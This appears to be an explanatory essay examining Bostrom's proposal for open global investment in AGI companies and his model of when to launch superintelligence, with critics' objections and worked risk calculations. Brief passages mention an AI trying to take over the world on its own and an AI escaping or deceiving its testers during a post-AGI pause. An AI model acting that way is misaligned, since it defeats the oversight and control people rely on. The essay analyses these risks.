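He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for global wealth, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If a fraction p of the world's people have equal stakes and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised project in which every American had an equal stake would have a coefficient of about 0.96, which is more unequal than share ownership. Bostrom thinks even this figure makes nationalisation look better than it is, because a secret government project might not stay under democratic control. For example, Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, until he became president.

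The ranking reverses under another common measure, the share received by the top 1%. If holdings in AGI Corp matched global wealth, the richest 1% would receive almost half of the $5 trillion, or about $30,000 each a year. In the nationalised project, each American would get about $14,500, so no 1% of humanity could receive more than 24%. OGI spreads ownership over more countries but concentrates more of it among the richest people. The estimate for shares also assumes that ownership of AGI Corp would follow the same pattern as ownership of other companies, but founders and early investors usually own much more of a new company than of an old one.

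Taxes would help some people who own no shares. The host country would tax the company's profits, and other countries would tax their residents' dividends and capital gains, which could pay for better public services. Bostrom adds that competition in the many-company version would turn some of the profit into lower prices. Neither effect would do much for someone in a country with few shareholders and little use of AI.

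If AGI gave humanity the resources of space, even a tiny fraction of them might be enough for anyone. Bostrom writes that an owner of 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of that holding. The arithmetic works, since 1,000 galaxies with 100 billion stars each contain 10^14 stars in total, and a thousandth of those is about 12 per person. One slightly generous shareholder would be enough, and there would be little reason to widen ownership.

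He doesn't rely on this, partly because we may live in a simulation or others may have a prior claim to the galaxies, possibilities he had considered in the cosmic host paper. Some people also want more than their neighbours have, however much that is. And a government deciding today whether to race for AGI will probably find a promise of solar systems less reassuring than shares with a current market price.

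### Rivals as shareholders

A state that owned 20% of a $1.5 trillion company would have $300 billion to lose by sabotaging it. Bostrom hopes that shareholdings like this would also make rival states less eager to race, but here the effect is smaller. Let V be the value of building AGI first, p the chance that a rival wins if it runs its own project, and s its share of the leading company. If it stays out, it gets sV. If it races, it gets pV + (1 − p)sV, less the cost of the project. Before costs, its gain from racing is therefore

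p(1 − s)V

and a 20% stake reduces that gain by only a fifth. If V is 100 and p is 30%, the gain falls from 30 to 24, even assuming that the host country lets a competitor keep its shares.

The stake matters more when racing is dangerous. If racing adds a 25% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everybody's winnings, the gain from racing is 22.5 for a rival without shares and 13 for a rival with 20%. Once the added risk passes about 55%, the shareholder does better by staying out. Bostrom similarly says that the chance to invest is certainly not enough today to make America's rivals abandon their projects, but might tip the balance if everyone could see that a race was extremely likely to end in disaster.

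These sums leave out military power. The American government might refuse to export the most capable systems, and a rival that received large dividends but had inferior weapons would have good reason to keep its own project. Bostrom accepts this, but argues that rivals would have an even stronger motive to compete with a project run by the American government, which would offer them neither dividends nor votes.

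### A Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat

Bostrom compares OGI with three other proposals. In a Manhattan Project for AGI, one state would run the work itself. A CERN for AGI would be a joint international laboratory, like the one near Geneva that operates the Large Hadron Collider. The third is named after Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global network of communications satellites and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. His judgements, which he calls brief and tentative, are these:

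| Criterion | Open global investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to present AI companies | Highest | Lower | Lower | Lower, since they might get only contract work |
| Government money | Little or none | Massive | Massive | Large contributions from members |
| Setting up | Quick, under existing company law | Slower, with a purpose-built organisation | Slow, with a treaty | Slow, with a treaty |
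| Who shares in gains and influence | Anyone able to buy shares | One country | Member states | Member states, roughly by contribution |
| Prevents rival projects by itself | No | No | No | No |

The need for secrecy is a strong argument against an international laboratory. Physicists at CERN have little to hide, but an AGI laboratory with staff from dozens of countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would struggle to stop anyone from stealing a model before it was safe to use. Bostrom also doubts that such a laboratory could work as fast as a company or a national project. He does think it would be fairer to other countries than a Manhattan Project, and perhaps more acceptable to the great powers.

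He prefers OGI to a Manhattan Project on concentration of power because a dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the government. If each independently blocked a reckless project half the time, only a quarter of such projects would go ahead. In practice, their decisions would be linked. A company that lobbies hard and a government afraid of falling behind China may well both say yes for the same reason, in which case requiring both to consent adds little protection.

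Intelsat comes closest to OGI, because its members expected a financial return and got one. It was eventually privatized, and its shares traded on the stock market from 2013 to 2020. Bostrom thinks that private shareholders would make an AGI project harder to seize, but that other governments might still prefer a consortium, because a partnership of states could seem a more dignified way to bring in a new era than a foreign corporation, and because members might avoid American tax on their share of the profits.

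Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026, makes the rival case. It also takes Intelsat as its model, and it attributes most of the benefit to two features: a monopoly on building AGI, and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. OGI-N has no monopoly. OGI-1 could have one inside the United States, but it would have one worldwide only if other countries closed or banned their own projects. Bostrom replies that America and China are unlikely to become willing to give up their own projects for a joint one, and that if they did, they might agree to give them up for AGI Corp instead. The second point is weaker, as he partly concedes, because a government could find it much easier to defer to a body it helped to found than to an American company in which it owned shares.

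### What the public could buy by the end of 2026

When Bostrom wrote the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all private, and he saw reasons for them to stay that way. He estimates that a listing costs a very large company about $100 million a year in compliance, which is trivial for these firms, but it also exposes their plans to competitors and makes them answer to investors who may not share their aims. He imagines a company having to tell Wall Street analysts that it gave up billions of dollars because of a 40% chance that its models were conscious. But he expected private money to become scarcer as the companies' costs rose into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

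Costs have risen that far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, nearly all of them new. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which also has an AI division, had raised $75 billion in June. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day.

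The model's basic condition is that developers are publicly traded, and this is much closer to being met than it was in mid-2025. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were already public. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%, so Microsoft's shareholders had an indirect stake in OpenAI.

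The listing itself did little to widen ownership. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered only about 5.4% of Anthropic. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for retail investors (ordinary individuals), which is at most 1.1% of the company. More people can buy shares later, but only at the price existing owners ask.

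Those owners had made most of the gains so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) reports a valuation of $965 billion in the last private round. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, wrote that he had turned down Anthropic's offer of shares in its first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion, because he didn't want to contribute to existential risk. The company's value has since risen about 1,500-fold, although an early investor's return would be smaller because later share sales diluted the early stakes.

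Dai objects that OGI legitimises enormous rewards for founders and early investors who, in his view, have made the world less safe. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He suggests that praise and blame may be a better response. He adds that OGI allows higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates don't approach 100%. His reply is a reasonable defence of the many-company version, but it works less well for OGI-1, where governments would change the rules in one company's favour and so add to its founders' windfall.

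Anthropic partly satisfies Bostrom's wish for owners with a mission to benefit humanity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company has put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares and have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. If they all do, they will give away roughly another 7% of the company, but they will choose where it goes.

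Foreign individuals can buy shares in a company on Nasdaq, subject to sanctions and their own countries' rules. Foreign states that want a large stake face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security. As Bostrom notes, it can block a controlling stake and sometimes a significant minority one, or cap foreign ownership and restrict foreigners' votes. Even though Japan is an ally, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed the purchase that June only after the government obtained a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese state fund owning 20% of an American AGI company under this system, though the OGI model would permit and even encourage it. Bostrom says such investments may need special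 waivers, but no public policy offers them.

### Whether shareholders could control safety

Anthropic's new shareholders bought a claim on profits but very little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9% of the votes, and Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them.

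This conflicts with the aims of OGI, since Bostrom says that votes as well as profits should ideally be widely distributed. The model still allows it, because he also suggests several share classes as a way for founders to keep control after a listing. His own illustration would allow an even wider gap between ownership and votes. If class C shares, with a thousand votes each, made up 1% of AGI Corp and the rest were class A, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Foreign investors could then own nearly the whole company and still be unable to change what it did. They would lose much of the influence that was supposed to make them less hostile.

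Even without winning votes, large investors can question directors, publish their concerns or sell their shares. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) starts by noting that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to investors. It draws on 60 interviews and on six roundtables that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most attendees came from stewardship teams, which monitor the companies a fund invests in and press them to change. The scale of this research suggests that some investors want a role in AI governance, but wanting one does not give them the power to stop a dangerous training run.

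Shareholders, who vote once a year, may also act too slowly. Bostrom thinks that if AI advances very fast, regulators and others who work through formal procedures won't keep up. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field, and says that outcomes will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. Shareholders don't hold those positions. In place of shareholder control, he proposes close contact between company and government, from regular meetings with a task force of officials to government representatives inside the company.

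A related objection is that owners who want profits will press the company to go faster. Another commenter on the paper cited tobacco and fossil fuel companies, whose incentives led staff to act against the public interest. Bostrom answers that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so the critic would have to show that companies are worse. His answer addresses corruption but hardly addresses speed, because a company that sells AI earns more by releasing a better model sooner, even when everyone in it is honest.

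Anthropic's filing gives some support to the objection. As Mowshowitz reads it, the business depends on AI that speeds up AI research, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without this. He also concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The founders can accept such a delay more easily because they hold a majority of votes, so outside shareholders can't remove them for it. Their majority therefore protects them from public pressure to move faster as well as from pressure to be more cautious. Which matters more depends on the founders, and six weeks is too short to show how much profit they would give up.

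Bostrom leaves most of the responsibility for safety to the host government, but present arrangements fall well short of his model. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. These measures resemble the stronger corporate governance in Bostrom's model, but companies can abandon them because they are voluntary, whereas his model lets the government forbid a release.

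One commenter told Bostrom that the model amounted to letting the companies do as they liked. He replied that this was "not quite right", since governments would act by regulating companies instead of running their own project. He also said that the model doesn't particularly address an AI that tries to take over the world on its own, which he regards as a danger under all of these arrangements. He told a critic who wanted no AGI at all that the paper takes no position on whether anyone should build it.

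### Whether the host would keep its promises

The United States would have the strongest motive to take over AGI Corp just when the company became most valuable. Bostrom expects the temptation to be greater than with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which protect themselves partly by placing factories in the districts of important politicians. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and the public might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere.

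He argues that property law would still protect foreigners better than an international agreement. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt promised Churchill that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war. But Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects ownership by requiring due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

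Bostrom acknowledges that American law allows the government to freeze or seize foreign assets in a national security crisis. In 2022, the United States and its allies immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, equal to a 20% stake in a $1.5 trillion company. A Canadian pension fund could reasonably trust the Fifth Amendment to protect its shares, but a state that might find itself in a confrontation with Washington has much less reason to. Such states matter most to Bostrom's argument, because the offer of shares is supposed to discourage them from racing to build AGI.

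Compensation may also fail to replace what an owner loses. One of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and seized within a decade. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them about $100 million. They have refused the money, which has since grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land. A country that bought shares to gain some say over AGI would be in a similar position if the government took the company and paid its shareholders compensation.

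The physical safeguards would be more reliable if a host agreed to them, but a government that regarded AGI as vital to its defence would hardly let six foreign countries switch it off. If it had already seized the data centres, its engineers could try to remove the off switch. Dispersing data centres abroad would also create more places from which someone might steal a model.

The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company listed its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation. The ruling is a small piece of evidence for Bostrom's view that an American company can defend itself in court against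 its own government. But the case concerned a label, not an attempt to take over the company, and the government has made none of the public pledges against nationalisation or forced sales that are part of the model.

Commenters also asked whether OGI could work in China, where investors have weaker protection and the Communist Party has more say over companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would count as OGI only if foreign investors could rely on their rights, so these problems make that version less likely but no less desirable. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where investors would also have to judge how likely their rights are to survive the arrival of AGI.

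## When to build superintelligence: the argument from the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's paper on who should own AGI companies leaves open when, or whether, they should build it. He turned to timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper he posted on his website and LessWrong in February. He asks which launch date would be best for people alive now, and concludes that they could gain from superintelligence even if it were quite likely to kill them all.

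Bostrom deliberately narrows the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, and he counts only people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would cut short about eight billion lives, but the absence of future generations doesn't make it worse. He also leaves out the cosmic host, digital minds and anything else that most educated people would find outlandish. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it might be part of a more complicated view. He had planned to add an analysis that counts future generations, but says he may never write it.

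Bostrom rejects the comparison some critics make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, but he argues that humanity has no such option, because about 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, which might kill the patient today, when the disease would probably kill them within months if left untreated.

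### Now or never

In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence today or never. Let L be the average number of years they have left without it, M the number they would have with a safe one, and P the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, often called P(doom). Launching gives them (1 − P) × M years on average, which is more than L whenever

P < 1 − L/M

Bostrom sets L at 40 years, because people worldwide live to about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He sets M at 1,400 years, so the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

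M is so large because he assumes that superintelligence would find a cure for ageing. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports his complaint that medicine treats diseases one by one and neglects their root cause, ageing. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, usually from an accident or another external cause. If that chance never rose, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Half of them would die within 970 years, and a few would live for many thousands.

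If ageing were incurable and people gained only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. It would be 67% if all of life after the launch were also twice as good as life is now. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could cure ageing therefore has a reason to reject the 97% figure, whatever their ethical views.

Bostrom told a critic on LessWrong that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy would go up. P also covers only extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out in its conclusion that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher still.

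### What a delay buys

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a good launch from 50% to 55%, but some people die in the meantime. If people have an average of 40 years left, a constant death rate would be 2.5% a year. A person's chance of living until the launch and then surviving it is therefore about 0.975 × 0.55, or 54%. That is higher than 50%, so the wait is worthwhile. If the risk is 10%, a year's work raises the chance of a good launch from 90% to 91%. Waiting would then be a mistake, because 0.975 × 0.91 is about 89%, which is lower than 90%.

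The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let d be the yearly death rate before the launch, D the much lower rate after it, and s the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

(d − D) / (d + s)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is about 0.105, and people who followed the rule would launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everybody.

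These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
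| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recomputed it found the mistake, and his formula agrees with the reader.)

A long wait is unnecessary when safety work progresses quickly, and when progress is very slow, waiting is pointless for people who would die before they benefited. Oddly, this means that pessimism about safety work can favor launching sooner. At a risk of 50%, someone who expects safety work to cut the risk by 10% a year should wait nine years, but someone who expects only 1% a year should launch immediately.

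Assuming a much longer lifespan after superintelligence would barely change the best time to launch it. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a lifespan of a billion years raises the risk at which people should launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%. One commenter complained that Bostrom could have made an immediate launch best in almost every case by choosing a lifespan of a million or a billion years, but that holds only when the alternative is never launching. Whether anyone can cure ageing matters far more. If people would gain only 20 years, they should launch at a risk of 6.4%, and the best wait from a 20% risk grows from eight months to nearly 11 years.

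The assumed death rate is more doubtful. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the next few years, when most people now alive have decades left. This clearly favours building superintelligence sooner. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the risk started at 20% and safety work cut it by 10% a year, the best wait would also be about 11 years. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so the true answer is between eight months and 11 years.

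### Impatience, better lives and a coin flip

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their future. The first is discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. The 40 years that people have without superintelligence are then worth 18, and the 1,400 they could have with it are worth 33. Because the longer life is now worth less than twice what they already have, the highest worthwhile risk in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%.

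A better life after the launch, by contrast, is a reason to launch earlier, but only up to a point. Suppose the risk is 50%, safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and people discount at 3%. Even if life after superintelligence were infinitely good, they should wait about three and a half years, because the better that life would be, the more they would lose if the launch went wrong.

Discounting the future more heavily can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. People who do so should wait longer if life after the launch is longer but no better, since the extra centuries mean less to them. They should launch sooner if that life is twice as good, because they don't want to postpone the improvement. With a 50% risk that safety work reduces by 10% a year, the best wait then falls from 7.7 years at Bostrom's low discount rate to 5.7 at his high one.

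Finally, an extra decade may be worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even if they were offered $10,000 as well. Economists describe such preferences with a curve on which value rises more slowly as the total grows, and health researchers have fitted similar curves to people's stated preferences about longer and shorter lives.

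The following waits assume that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk now: 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

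None of the three has much effect on the waits at this rate of progress, and all of them leave the risk at launch high. In the last row, people who dislike gambling with their lives and start from a 50% risk still launch when it has fallen to 20.6%. Discounting matters far more when progress is slower. If safety work reduced the risk by only 1% a year, people facing a 50% risk should launch immediately in the basic model, but wait 29 years if they discounted the future at 3%.

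### The old, the young and the poor

No single date is best for everyone. In the basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with eight years left should want superintelligence now. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, and longer still if the model allowed for how rarely people die in their twenties and thirties. People who are ill or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

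Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as many moral philosophers do, would make the best date for building superintelligence earlier. The argument applies to the poor too, because he finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The argument depends on what makes someone worse off. If having few years left does, the old get extra weight. If about 70 years makes a full life and more adds little, the young get the extra weight because they haven't had a full life yet, and the best date for building superintelligence moves much later. Bostrom rejects the second idea. He thinks people find it plausible because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two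 thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The survivors were willing to give up even less when asked again a year later.

All this assumes that the poor would get the treatment. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that it might go only to billionaires, of whom there are about 3,000. If so, average global life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Bostrom says that broader questions about who benefits are outside the paper's scope, but they directly affect its results, because a launch that risked everyone's life and lengthened only a few lives if it succeeded would be a very bad gamble for almost everyone.

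### Pausing before or after the capability exists

People can delay superintelligence by slowing down the research that leads to AGI, or by finishing the research and then holding back the system before deploying it widely. Bostrom thinks the second kind of pause is much more valuable because researchers would have the real system to test, could increase its abilities slowly while watching for failures, and could use it to help with their work.

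In his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes possible, and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk almost in half, and each later year reduces it much less. If AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, the best pause lasts about four months when today's risk is 5%, nine months when it is 20%, and 1.3 years when it is 50%.

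Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. With a 50% risk in the same scenario, they should build AGI immediately instead of waiting five years, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a risk of about 26%, compared with 20% on the slower route, but they would avoid five years of ordinary mortality, which in the model kills about 12% of people.

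The length of the second pause should depend on what researchers discover during it. Bostrom models this by supposing that the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run an imperfect test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and revise their estimate after each result. If AGI already exists and later progress is slow, the best policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%.

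Tests don't always make people more cautious. In one scenario, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results let people stop waiting early. Testing still improves the outcome on average, but only if those in charge are willing to act on bad results as well as good ones.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair description of the paper's advice about reaching AGI, but not of its advice about deploying it. Bostrom adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody can simply set the date. Jan Kulveit, who had led FHI's forecasting project during the pandemic, predicted in the discussion that people would still quote the paper as vague support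 for going faster. Bostrom agreed this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message.

### Counting future generations

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The loss from waiting in that paper was the wasted energy of the stars, which will last for billions of years. The 2026 paper instead considers the lives lost during a delay among people now alive, who have about 40 years left.

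With the same starting point of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the basic 2026 model gives a wait of 9.4 years. If the only loss from waiting is that cosmic resources run down evenly over a billion years, the best wait is about 170 years, by which time the risk has fallen to around one in 100 million. Both results assume the same technology and safety research, and differ only in whose interests count.

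The longer wait assumes that nothing else destroys humanity first. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of some other existential catastrophe, which superintelligence would prevent, the best wait falls to about 38 years and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Binder (2021) had already weighed these two dangers against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who wanted to survive to accept even more risk.

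Bostrom has long known that the two perspectives lead to different conclusions. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. The new paper quantifies this argument.

Most people probably care about future generations as well as people now alive, and even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. A LessWrong reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety work that cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The sacrifice would be shared unevenly,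 because in the model about a quarter of people would die during those 11 years and get none of the extra centuries.

### Whether only existing people should count

The harshest criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that had accepted a grant on MRI's behalf. He called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" and likened it to the view of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that humanity would probably have died out long ago if earlier generations had reasoned this way, because they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality.

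Bostrom replied that governments also give little weight to people who don't yet exist. They spend much more on present citizens than on storing nuclear waste or slowing climate change, and they leave large debts to the next generation. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, whereas on the paper's view nothing very bad would have happened.

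Habryka's example is a good reason not to base policy on the person-affecting view alone. It is a weaker reason not to study that view, since a person can learn what follows from one consideration without thinking it is the only one that matters. Bostrom said he had done the same for the opposite view in his earlier papers, which were even further from how governments make decisions.

Habryka's complaint about presentation is more damaging. He pointed out that Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without saying that this holds only if future generations don't count. In the LessWrong version of the paper, Bostrom also writes that it becomes "plausible" that we would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version on his website it becomes "clear". "Clear" is hard to justify when the paper's results depend so heavily on invented rates of progress.

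Kulveit objected that, even if only existing people count, they want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many want their children to be happy, or want the world to continue after them, and a calculation based on years of healthy life leaves this out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later date, but that people also love their parents, who need an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He left the wish for humanity to continue to the analysis he hasn't written. But people alive now have this wish, so a person-affecting analysis should include it, which would make the best date later.

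Others in the discussion doubted that the wish is very strong. One commenter cited a survey in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way, and noted that people are having fewer children almost everywhere. These facts suggest that most people aren't longtermists, but not that they would accept a one-in-five chance of extinction in return for a longer life.

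### Surgery on eight billion patients

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation that risks only their own life, whereas the people who launch superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including those who had refused. Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a social planner choose the date. Bostrom replied that analysing an operation's risks can help the patient decide, and that the same analysis is useful for AI whoever ought to make the decision.

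That separates the calculation from the decision, but the analogy is still misleading. Bostrom's own account of the old and the young shows that the best date differs with age, so humanity can't be treated as a single patient. Launching early because an 80-year-old wants it would put a 20-year-old at risk for the 80-year-old's benefit. Doctors can't operate on one person to save another without the first person's consent, even if the operation would increase total years lived.

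Another commenter pressed this point by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says that P could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the certain killing monstrous. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

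Bostrom answered that there may be good reasons to distinguish between killing people and allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results are the same. He also noted that many egalitarians would object to the lottery because it would leave some people dead and give others enormously long lives. These distinctions are reasonable, but they show that other things matter here besides the expected number of years, and consent is an obvious candidate.

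In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. A commenter, cousin_it, feared that a few powerful people might align superintelligence with their own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. To include this in the simplest formula, suppose there is a probability W of a life that is as bad as the good outcome is good, and just as long. Launching is then a net gain in life only if P + 2W is below 97%, so each percentage point of W counts as much as two points of extinction risk. Someone who took this possibility seriously would need much better odds than Bostrom's to favor launching.

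### How fast safety improves

Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and doing so would be hard because we can't launch a superintelligence several times and count the failures. Bostrom therefore tries rates from 0% to 99% a year and advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. This is an honest way to handle the uncertainty, but it leaves the results uncertain too. Someone who faces a 50% risk and doesn't know whether the rate will be 1% or 10% a year can't tell whether to launch today or wait for most of a decade.

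The advice to reach AGI quickly also relies on the assumption in Bostrom's model that the risk depends on how long people have worked on safety and at what stage, but not on how fast AI itself has advanced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If the danger instead comes from safety work falling behind, rushing to AGI would make the system more dangerous when it arrived, and the pause afterwards would start from a higher risk.

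Bostrom plausibly expects large gains from studying the finished system, but these require developers to keep it under control while they study it. If the AI could escape or deceive its testers, those months would be the most dangerous. He allows for some danger in this period, such as new biological weapons made with nearly finished systems, but treats it as a reason to keep the pause short.

Progress in medicine could matter as much as progress in safety. If people stopped dying of old age before anyone launched superintelligence, they would lose much less by waiting. In Bostrom's scenario where AGI already exists and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates fall immediately to those of healthy 20-year-olds. One critic complained that he works out the effects of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom answered that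 longevity research has been slow so far, though AI might speed it up before superintelligence exists.

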